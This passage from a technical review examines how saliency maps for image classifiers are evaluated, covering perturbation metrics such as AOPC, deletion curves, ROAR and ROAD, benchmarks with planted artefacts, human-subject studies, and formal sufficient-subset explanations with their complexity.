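The randomisation test can show that a map doesn't depend on what a network has learned, but a map that passes it may still mark the wrong pixels. Unless researchers planted the cause of a decision themselves, they don't know which pixels are right. Most therefore score a map indirectly, by removing the regions it ranks highest and measuring how quickly the class score falls.

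### Removing regions in order of importance

Samek and colleagues proposed a general form of this test in 2015, called *region perturbation*:

1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by their values in the map.
2. Replace the pixels of the highest-ranked region with random values and record the class score.
3. Leave that region altered, replace the next one, and continue for L steps.
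4. Average the drops in the score.

The result is the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1 / (L + 1) × Σ (f(x₀) − f(x_k)), summed over k from 0 to L

Here x₀ is the intact image, x_k is the image after k replacements, and f is the class score. A method's AOPC is the average over many images, and a higher value is better.

Suppose two maps mark the same three regions but rank them differently:

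| | Intact | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better order | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.425 |
| Worse order | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 0.31 |

For the better order, the drops are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 1.7 / 4 = 0.425. For the worse order, they are 0, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.8, which average 1.25 / 4 = 0.3125. Both maps end at the same score, so the difference comes only from how early the important regions appear.

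For the *deletion curve*, Petsiuk and colleagues keep removing pixels until the whole image is gone. The score is the area under the curve, which Schinagl and colleagues write as the average class score over all the steps, so a lower value is better. The *insertion curve* instead starts with a black, plain or blurred image and adds the original pixels, most important first, so a higher value is better.

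The toy network with patches A and B shows why researchers usually report both. Suppose the image also has two irrelevant patches, C and D. One map ranks the patches A, B, C, D, and a worse one ranks them A, C, D, B.

| | A, B, C, D | A, C, D, B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, if either patch suffices | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Insertion, if either patch suffices | 1 | 1 |
| Deletion, if both are needed | 0 | 0 |
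| Insertion, if both are needed | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If either patch suffices, adding A alone restores the full score, so insertion does not show that the second map ranks B last. If both are needed, removing A alone destroys the score, so deletion does not show B's low rank. Deletion does show occlusion's weakness with redundant evidence. If either patch suffices, occlusion ranks the four patches arbitrarily, and a random order has an average deletion score of 0.58.

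### An early ranking of three methods

Samek and colleagues used region perturbation to compare gradients, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They tested 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. Each step replaced a 9-by-9-pixel square with random values. They took 100 steps, which altered 15.7 percent of the image, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

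LRP had the highest AOPC on all three data sets. Deconvolution came second, well ahead of a random order, and gradients came last. On SUN397, gradients did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that the classifier's gradients were less meaningful there because it was trained on MIT Places and the SUN397 images were unfamiliar to it.

Samek and colleagues argue that the test doesn't favour LRP, their own method, because it doesn't use LRP's rule that the pixels' shares must add up to the class score. They also kept LRP's earlier settings instead of tuning them for the comparison. Both points make the result more credible, though a comparison by people with no stake in any of the methods would be better evidence.

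They also treated small image files as a sign of good maps. On ImageNet, JPEGs of the maps averaged 13 kilobytes for LRP, 18 for deconvolution and 22 for gradients. File size mostly measures how noisy a map looks, so a blank map would score best.

AOPC also depends on the images and the network. It was higher on ImageNet than on the scenes, where evidence for the class is often spread over the whole image. In another experiment, it rose as a network became more accurate during training. AOPC is therefore useful for comparing methods on one network and one set of images, but a value of 0.4 means little by itself.

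### Testing one perturbation with another

Region perturbation and deletion curves are themselves occlusion experiments, so missingness bias, the filling's own effect on the score, distorts them too.

Missingness bias can be very large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. When they trained new networks of the same design on photographs altered in this way, accuracy reached 63.53 percent. Missing information therefore explains at most 13 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost, and missingness bias probably explains most of the rest.

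The test can also favour maps made with the same filling. Suppose an occlusion map and a deletion curve use the same grey squares. The occlusion map ranks first the square whose removal lowers the score most, so no other map can lower the score more in the first deletion step. This holds even if the score fell only because the grey square looked like part of a maze. From the second step on, another map can do better, because occlusion tests squares only one at a time.

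Schinagl and colleagues trained their map generator on deletion and insertion scores, so a fair test would have to use a different measure, or at least a different filling for the removed parts of the image.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues try to remove the effect of unfamiliar images by training new networks on them. They call the method *ROAR*, short for RemOve And Retrain:

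1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and used the worst possible ranking, which put the informative inputs last. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as if the ranking had been good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 uninformative inputs had been removed.

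They then tested 18 kinds of map on ImageNet, a collection of bird photographs and a collection of food photographs. With five levels of removal and five networks for each setting, this required 1,350 training runs. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation had seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining they did no better than a random order or a simple edge detector.

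Averaging 15 gradient maps from noisy copies of the image did no better than random. Averaging the squares of the maps (SmoothGrad-Squared) or taking their variance (VarGrad) did far better than random.

Of the methods Hooker and colleagues tested, guided backpropagation is the closest to deconvolution. They did not test occlusion, random masks or mask searches. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) includes a mask search, extremal perturbations, in a ROAR test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A network trained without the 70 percent of pixels that guided backpropagation ranked highest was as accurate as the original. Extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did best, slightly ahead of the paper's own method. Smoothing the maps from the paper's method nearly removed the difference, so extremal perturbations may have done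 well partly because their masks are smooth.

### What retraining cannot settle

ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks, which may use different evidence from the network that the map is meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that the score therefore depends more on which features matter in the data set than on which ones the original network uses. Suppose every photograph of a class contains both patch A and patch B, and the original network learned to use only A. A correct map marks A. When A is removed from the photographs, a new network can learn to use B and be just as accurate, so ROAR gives the correct map a bad score.

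Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant evidence is gone. They test several levels of removal so that a sudden drop can reveal such copies. This helps detect redundancy in the data, but in the example accuracy would drop only when B was removed, even though the original network never used B.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels can also give the retrained network a clue to the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that reports whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can read the answer from the hole, so its accuracy stays high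 and the good map fails the test.

To measure this effect, they trained a network on only the outlines of the holes, with no pixels from the photographs. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy for one method's maps, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on complete images. A random mask contains no clue to the class, which may partly explain why Hooker and colleagues found that some methods did worse than a random order.

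Finally, the score depends on the shape of the removed areas. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph without using information about any network. The retrained networks were 71 percent accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 percent accurate when they formed a single, randomly placed rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can largely make up for scattered gaps, but a rectangle may hide a bird's whole head.

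They also blurred the maps slightly, which cannot add information about the network, yet the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring may still have made some maps more useful, because averaging neighbouring values reduces noise in the ranking. The experiment with random rectangles is stronger evidence of bias, since neither kind of random mask depended on what a network used.

### Hiding the holes

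Rong and colleagues designed *ROAD*, short for RemOve And Debias, to stop the outline of the removed pixels from revealing the class. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

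One study compared eight kinds of map on CIFAR-10, all based on Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation. It ranked the methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. When a single colour replaced the removed pixels, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 after retraining. With the study's new way of filling in those pixels, the correlation rose to 0.61.

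The new filling also made retraining almost unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. When the removed pixels were filled with a single colour, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which reduces the time needed to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

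This makes the test much more practical, but agreement between two versions of a test does not show that either measures faithfulness, because they could share a bias. Song and colleagues found that both favour blurred maps. Blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR. The filling probably contributes to this. It restores a single missing pixel quite accurately from its neighbours but cannot restore the middle of a large hole, so more of the picture is lost when a map marks compact areas.

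### Do the scores agree with one another?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) asked how reliable the scores are, as psychologists do with questionnaires. They compared four explanation methods and an edge detector on one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The scores were AOPC, replacing either the most or the least important pixels first, and *faithfulness*, which they define as the correlation between a pixel's value in the map and the effect of changing that pixel alone. They replaced pixels with either the average colour or a random colour.

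Measuring faithfulness this way is circular. Single-pixel occlusion with the same filling would have a correlation of 1, because its map consists of exactly the effects that the score measures.

To find out whether different images lead to the same ranking of methods, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

α is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. If the observed disagreement is 0.4 and chance would give 0.5, α is only 0.2. The study also tested whether different methods' scores rise and fall together from image to image, and whether different scoring measures agree about the same maps.

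They found that the scores varied greatly between images, depended on details such as the filling, and did not seem to measure the same thing. The variation between images matters most to someone judging a single map, because the method with the best average over 10,000 images can still produce a worse map than its competitors for that image. Retraining doesn't help here, because ROAR scores only a method as a whole.

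The disagreement between measures can greatly change a method's rank. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranked methods by 11 measures of faithfulness, and occlusion came anywhere from 2nd to 16th. It was 8th by ROAD, 12th by insertion and 15th by deletion. The low rank by deletion also shows that occlusion can lose its advantage after the first step. With so many measures, a researcher could find one that favours almost any method, so it seems sensible to choose the measure before seeing the results.

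Blücher and colleagues studied one source of the disagreement in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024). As *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) describes the problem, rankings of explanations change with the type of occlusion, whether one removes the most or the least important pixels first. The difference between the two areas is more reliable:

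SRG = area when the least important go first − area when the most important go first

The subtraction cancels any drop in the class score that a filling causes equally in both orders. For the four patches above, the SRG is 0.5 for the order A, B, C, D and 0 for A, C, D, B, in both versions of the network. The SRG therefore reveals the misplaced patch in both versions, whereas deletion and insertion each fail to reveal it in one. The subtraction cannot remove an effect that differs between the orders, for example when the most important pixels form one large hole and the least important ones are scattered.

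### Four ways of masking a breast scan

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much the choice of masking matters in medical images. They used 1,022 magnetic resonance scans of single breasts, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer on 792 scans and kept 116 for testing. The model classified 57 percent of the test scans correctly. That is low for medical use, but a map can still be faithful to a mediocre classifier.

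The study's seven methods use the transformer's gradients, its *attention*, which determines how much each patch draws on the others, or both. Last-layer Attention shows the attention in the final layer, and Attention Rollout combines it across layers. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR also use the gradient of the class score. The other two are Grad-CAM and its variant HiResCAM. The study did not include occlusion, sampling, mask search or deconvolution.

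Poolpol and colleagues masked patches in four ways. "Black" and "white" patches were 10 standard deviations below and above the average brightness, respectively, which is outside the range of the test scans. The third way filled patches with the lowest brightness in the scan. The fourth, *attention masking*, excludes a patch from the transformer's calculations, much as deleting its token does. They removed patches in steps of 5 percent and measured the area under the deletion curve. The table shows the methods that explain a particular class, and lower values are better.

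| Method | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the masking. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM take the top two places in every column, and HiResCAM comes last of the five. Gradient Attention Rollout leads with black patches, Grad-CAM leads with the lowest brightness and with white, and they tie with attention masking. The differences between them are small compared with their confidence intervals, which overlap in every column. GMAR's place is less certain,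 because the paper also gives it a score of about 0.446 with attention masking, which would put it behind HiResCAM.

The masking had a much larger effect on how well the test could distinguish good maps from random ones. The best method beat a random order by only 0.009 with black patches, but by 0.176 with attention masking. A classifier that gave every scan the same three probabilities would score one third on average over the classes, and all the scores with black patches are close to that. A few black patches therefore probably made the output almost meaningless, wherever they were.

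Convolutional networks can't use attention masking, but filling patches with the lowest brightness worked almost as well, with a lead of 0.153 over a random order. Dark areas are probably common in these scans, so such patches would be less unusual inputs for the classifier. For these networks, it therefore seems reasonable to try several fillings and prefer those that clearly separate at least some maps from a random order.

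The type of test changed some results too. With attention masking, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score. It scored 0.637, compared with 0.621 for Gradient Attention Rollout and 0.505 for a random order. But when Poolpol and colleagues counted only the first 30 percent of deletion steps, Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM. Grad-SAM clearly beat a random order on deletion but not on insertion, where it scored 0.525.

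Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout produce the same map for every class, so comparing them directly with the other methods would be unfair. Poolpol and colleagues therefore averaged each of the other methods' maps over the three classes. This worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, while Last-layer Attention scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's lead thus came from its maps being specific to a class, and a ranking that mixes the two kinds of map would hide this.

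## Do the maps find planted causes and help people judge a network?

Deletion curves and ROAR score a map by altering images, so the score depends partly on what replaces the removed pixels. Two other tests largely avoid this problem. In one, researchers plant a cause, for example by putting a watermark on every image of one class, and check whether a map marks it. In the other, they measure whether people who are given maps judge a network better than people who aren't.

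Both are stricter than judging maps by eye, which *AttributionLab* (2023) describes as prone to confirmation bias.

### A watermark that the network has to use

A network may not use a cause planted in its training data. If every X-ray with cancer has a watermark, for example, the network may still learn to recognise tumours and ignore the watermark. A map that marks the tumour would then be right, but the test would count it as wrong. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this flaw in an earlier data set that showed dogs and birds on matching backgrounds. A network trained on it was accurate with the animal alone, the background alone, or both.

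They raise a similar objection to Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, a benchmark that compares maps across pairs of networks and pairs of images. Yang expects an object paired with a background label to get a high score, but the network could rely on the background alone.

To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues destroy the original evidence:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and assign the labels at random.
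2. Add an artefact to every image with the positive label and leave the others unchanged.
3. Train a ResNet-34 from scratch and keep it if its test accuracy is over 95 percent.
4. Measure what share of a map's total attribution lies in the region where the artefact can appear.

The birds no longer carry any information about the label, so an accurate network must be using the artefact, and the share should be close to 100 percent. This also holds for images without the artefact, because the network can use its absence as evidence for the negative label.

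Zhou and colleagues used five artefacts: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours and a stripe of noise. Of 100 networks, 70 were accurate enough. None of the five methods tested consistently put close to 100 percent of the attribution in the artefact regions. SHAP did best, with 69 percent in regions that covered 40 percent of the image on average, where a random map would put 40 percent. With SHAP, a pixel inside the region got roughly three times as much attribution as one outside.

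The version of SHAP in this test combines gradients instead of sampling masks, so the result is weak evidence about KernelSHAP. The experiment included LIME but no other method from the four families, such as occlusion, RISE, mask search or deconvolution.

The measure is also rather strict, because faint attribution adds up over a large area. If the artefact covers 10 percent of the image and is five times as bright in the map as everything else, a person would notice it at once, but its share of the total attribution is only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36 percent.

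Maps usually showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME can hide a watermark, but it can't create one by hiding an empty corner, so a LIME map can mislead people about why the network gave the negative label. SHAP was better at finding conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, although people need the most help with faint ones.

In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability r, which made the birds informative again. They used Shapley values to calculate how much credit the artefact should get for a perfect network's accuracy. Accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the artefact, and at most r with the bird alone.

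- If the artefact comes first, it adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it comes second, it adds at least 1 − r.
- If the bird comes first, it adds at most r − 0.5. If it comes second, it adds nothing.

The two Shapley values sum to 0.5, so the artefact's share is at least (0.5 + 1 − r) / 2 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5 − r. With r = 0.8, it should get at least 70 percent. The share SHAP gave the artefact fell as r rose for watermarks, as expected, but not for the other artefacts. This is not strictly an error, because the calculation divides accuracy over a whole data set, while SHAP divides the output for one image. But a reader still can't use the map to judge how heavily a network relies on an artefact.

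The blurred border would be a good test of occlusion's weakness with duplicated evidence, because any piece of the blur may be enough to produce the positive label.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, used a program to draw images of 50 artificial bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and the program can leave out any part. In half of the 50,000 training images, they removed a random number of parts, from none to all five. Removing a bird's beak therefore doesn't take the image outside these networks' training distribution, whereas covering part of a photograph with a grey square would do so for a network trained on ordinary photographs.

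They scored maps in three ways. *Completeness* measures whether a map marks enough parts to identify the bird and leaves out parts and background objects that don't matter. *Correctness* compares the map's ranking of the parts with the drop in the logit when each part is removed. The score is 0.5 + ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation, so an unrelated ranking scores 0.5. *Contrastivity* measures whether maps for two classes mark the parts that belong to each.

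| Network | LIME, completeness | RISE, completeness | RISE, correctness | RISE, contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

LIME was clearly better than RISE at finding the relevant parts. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse methods such as RISE do badly because the parts are small. They did not score LIME for correctness or contrastivity because they treated its output as a set of marked regions without a ranking, although they could have used LIME's coefficients to rank the regions. The zeros for LIME in their results table represent these missing scores rather than measured failures.

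RISE's correctness score of 0.56 on ResNet-50 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.12. Most other methods did little better on that network, and Hesse and colleagues call correctness a weakness of every method they examined. The maps were better at finding the important parts than at showing which mattered most.

However, this test measures "true" importance by removing one part at a time, which is occlusion with an ideal filling. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a simplified network that processes each part separately. The assumption is doubtful here because the parts are partly redundant. There are 2,592 possible combinations of parts and only 50 species, so beak, wings and tail alone would identify about four out of five randomly chosen species. Removing the feet may change the output little even if the network uses them.

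Occluding whole parts would have the same built-in advantage here as it has on Tomsett and colleagues' faithfulness score. Hesse and colleagues did not test this method, SHAP, mask search or guided backpropagation.

### A hospital tag that nobody mentioned

In practice, someone inspecting a network usually doesn't know which artefact to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a *spurious signal*, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

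They first confirmed that each defective network relied on the signal. When they added the signal to images the network had assigned to other classes, its answer had to change to the planted class more than 85 percent of the time. For a sound network, the figure had to be below 10 percent.

They then compared maps by structural similarity. The table gives the results for hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age and the signal was a tag. A "correct map" marks only the tag.

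| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network, image with tag: similarity to the correct map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network, image with tag: similarity to the same map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Image without tag: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Guided backpropagation was best at marking a tag the network used, but it also came closest to marking a tag the network ignored. This fits the evidence that its pictures are partly copies of the input, since a copy would include the tag whether or not the network used it.

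Adebayo and colleagues stress these false alarms. But the first two rows differ by 0.20 for guided backpropagation, about as much as for Integrated Gradients and more than for the other two methods. Someone with both networks could therefore learn something by comparing their guided backpropagation maps, but with only one network, they might easily mistake the tag in a sound network's map for a defect.

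The last row covers people who don't suspect the tag and look at images without it. With guided backpropagation, the defective network's maps look much like those of a sound one. The other methods' maps differ more, but gradient maps are noisy and might differ as much between two sound networks, so a viewer would have no reason to be alarmed. With the blurred background, all four methods did poorly even on images that contained the signal.

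Guided backpropagation is the only one of the four methods closely related to deconvolution, and none of them covers, samples or searches for regions. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more positive conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a score for comparing explanations of all types. But a score may detect differences between maps that a person looking at a single map would miss.

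### Wolves in the snow

The best-known evidence that maps help people comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier used a weighted sum of features from Inception and learned to predict "wolf" whenever it detected snow.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Two predictions were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's maps and answered again.

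| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The effect is large, but the experiment had no control group. Twelve of the students had already thought of the snow, and some of the others might have noticed it on a second look without a map, since being asked the same question twice suggests that there is something to find. The result shows that a LIME map can make a simple defect obvious to people trained to look for one.

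Adebayo and colleagues included a control group in a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some had a warning about possible spurious signals.

People who saw only the defective classifier's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradients of noisy copies of the image, gave it a median of 3, with or without the warning. The maps seem to have lowered people's confidence, but only to the middle of the scale, so people did not reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on concepts the user names in advance, and only after a warning. The study did not test any of the four families on people.

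### Can people tell when the network is wrong?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, studied a more ordinary task. They showed people a photograph with a ResNet-34's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. Each person judged 30 photographs with either one type of explanation or none. The final sample had 161 people for ImageNet and 159 for photographs of dog breeds, with at least 30 in each group.

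One group saw maps from extremal perturbations, the method chosen to represent mask search. Another group saw the output of a program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. This control is useful because it shows what people gain from a highlighted object alone.

| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
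| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, extremal perturbation maps raised participants' accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. This difference could easily be due to chance, since its standard error, based on the spread between participants, is about 1.9 points. On dog breeds, the maps lowered accuracy by 5 points, a drop that Nguyen and colleagues found statistically significant.

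All of these figures are low for the task. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third had adversarial perturbations that made the classifier mislabel them. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right 67 percent of the time, more often than any group was when judging dog breeds.

The maps seem to have done harm by making people more willing to accept labels. On unaltered dog photographs, people shown extremal perturbations accepted 73 percent of the labels, while people without a map accepted 67 percent. Those shown the maps accepted correct labels slightly more often (79 percent against 75) but rejected wrong ones much less often (32 percent against 42).

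Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how often people would be right if easy and hard photographs were as common as they are in ImageNet. This estimate is more favorable to the maps. People shown only the confidence score would be right 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent for the best group shown a highlighted map.

The classifier labels most ImageNet photographs correctly and confidently, so people do better by accepting more labels. People shown extremal perturbations accepted 97 percent of these correct, confident labels, and people shown no map accepted 92 percent. The group shown only the most conspicuous object accepted 96 percent, although its maps contained no information about the classifier. Much of the gain therefore probably has little to do with explaining the network.

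Maps that located the object more accurately did not help people more. For extremal perturbations, the correlations between three measures of localisation and people's accuracy were close to zero. The researchers also tried SHAP in a pilot study but dropped it because its maps were too noisy to be useful.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) found a similar tendency to agree in studies with nearly 1,000 participants. People found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they used the explanations to pick the correct prediction from four, they were right about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. HIVE tested Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable, but none of the four families. It had no comparison group without explanations, so it does not show how much the explanations changed people's judgement.

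### Why the maps helped with wolves but not with dogs

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) had 1,150 participants study a classifier's decisions, with or without maps, and then predict its answers on new images. Occlusion was one of the mapping methods. Maps helped when the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background, and some maps also helped people learn how a classifier identified leaves. None helped with a harder pair of ImageNet classes. The methods were the same in all three tasks, so the usefulness of a map must depend heavily on the task.

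The difference depends partly on whether the cause occupies a particular part of the image. Snow and hospital tags do, so a map can mark them. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may affect the contrast or grain of the whole X-ray, leaving no particular region for a map to mark, as with the sepia tone in Ribeiro and colleagues' example.

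Knowing the location also doesn't always identify the cause. A viewer can see snow when a map marks the ground under a wolf, but when a map marks a dog's body, the network may have used the colour, coat length or chest shape. Nguyen and colleagues report that maps of dogs often marked a large part of the body without singling out a feature. The maps may therefore look equally reasonable for the right breed and a similar wrong one, which would explain why they led people to accept wrong labels. Similarly, when the cause is a blurred background, a map that marks it correctly may lead the viewer to blame the scenery instead of the blur.

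Finally, it matters whether the user already suspects a particular signal. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected signal and making the map for the class that goes with it. If a hospital tag is linked to one age group, the user would choose X-rays with the tag and make the map for that age group. A user who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to do this. The students in the wolf experiment didn't have to make this choice themselves, because half of the ten or so photographs showed the snow and the question was about wolves.

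### Are planted causes too simple or too strange?

A watermark or a cartoon bird may have little in common with the evidence networks use in real photographs. That evidence is often spread over several parts of an object, and a network may combine it in ways that no planted artefact reproduces. A method might therefore fail on a planted strip of coloured noise and still work well on photographs of dogs.

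Hesse and colleagues admit that their birds do not represent natural images, and compare their approach to a controlled laboratory experiment. When they used real photographs as backgrounds and added textures to the parts, the results hardly changed, because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This is some reassurance that the results do not depend on the drawing style, but it does not test networks that rely on the background.

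The objection matters more when a method passes such a test than when it fails. Finding a bright tag in the corner of an X-ray is about as easy as the task can get, so success there is weak evidence that the method would find a subtle natural cause. If a method misses a cause that the network certainly used, there seems little reason to rely on it when the cause is unknown. A failure matters little, however, if the artefact is unlike anything the user is worried about, such as a blurred border when the user only wants to know whether the network uses the tags.

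Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a trial run before using a method on a real network. The user trains a second network that is guaranteed to rely on a known artefact and checks whether the method marks it. The trial works best if the artefact resembles the suspected one in size, position and visibility. A hospital worried about tags would add tags to its own X-rays, assign the labels at random and train one more network.

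## Can an explanation be proved instead of estimated?

Formal explanation methods look for a set of pixels and prove that, if those pixels stay fixed, no allowed change to the others alters the predicted class. None of the four families guarantees anything about untested images. For example, a preservation mask may keep the class score high with a blurred background but not with a different one.

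### Sufficient subsets

Researchers call such a set a *sufficient subset*. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define it for an image x, a set S of its pixels and a limit ε on how far the other pixels may change:

S is sufficient if the network predicts the same class for every image that matches x on S and stays within ε of x elsewhere

The whole image is always sufficient, so the useful subsets are *minimal* ones, which stop being sufficient if any single pixel is left out. A simple procedure finds one:

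1. Start with every pixel in S.
2. Take one pixel out and check whether S is still sufficient.
3. If it isn't, put the pixel back.
4. Do this once for each pixel.

In the two-patch network where either patch suffices, {A} and {B} are both minimal sufficient subsets if the other patch may be hidden. The procedure returns {B} if it tries to remove A first, and {A} if it tries to remove B first. If the network needs both patches, the only sufficient subset is {A, B}. Like a preservation mask, the result distinguishes the two versions of the network but doesn't show whether another minimal subset exists.

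A minimal subset is also not always the smallest. If a network recognises a dog either from patch A alone or from B and C together, {A} and {B, C} are both minimal.

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies a weaker, probabilistic version for functions with yes-or-no inputs. It calls a set of inputs S *δ-relevant* if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when the inputs outside S are random. Suppose either patch A or patch B is enough to keep the score at 1, and each patch outside S is visible half the time. When S is empty, the score stays at 1 in three of the four cases, so the empty set is 0.75-relevant. For any higher δ, S must contain A or B.

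### Why small subsets are hard to find

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists is NP^PP-complete for any δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. The NP part comes from the number of candidate sets, and the PP part comes from checking each one, which means counting outcomes over all possible values of the other inputs.

In practice, checking a set is easier than finding a small one. Ten thousand random images are enough to estimate a probability to within about 0.01. That shows whether the probability is above or below δ, unless the two are very close. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also studied a version of the problem that ignores such close cases, but finding a small set remained hard.

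Finding a set close in size to the smallest is also hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set at most d^(1−α) times as large as the smallest one, where d is the number of inputs and α is any positive number. For the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image and α = 0.1, that factor is about 17,000, so no fast algorithm can give even this almost useless guarantee in general. These are worst-case results about all possible functions, though, and a particular trained network may be much easier to explain.

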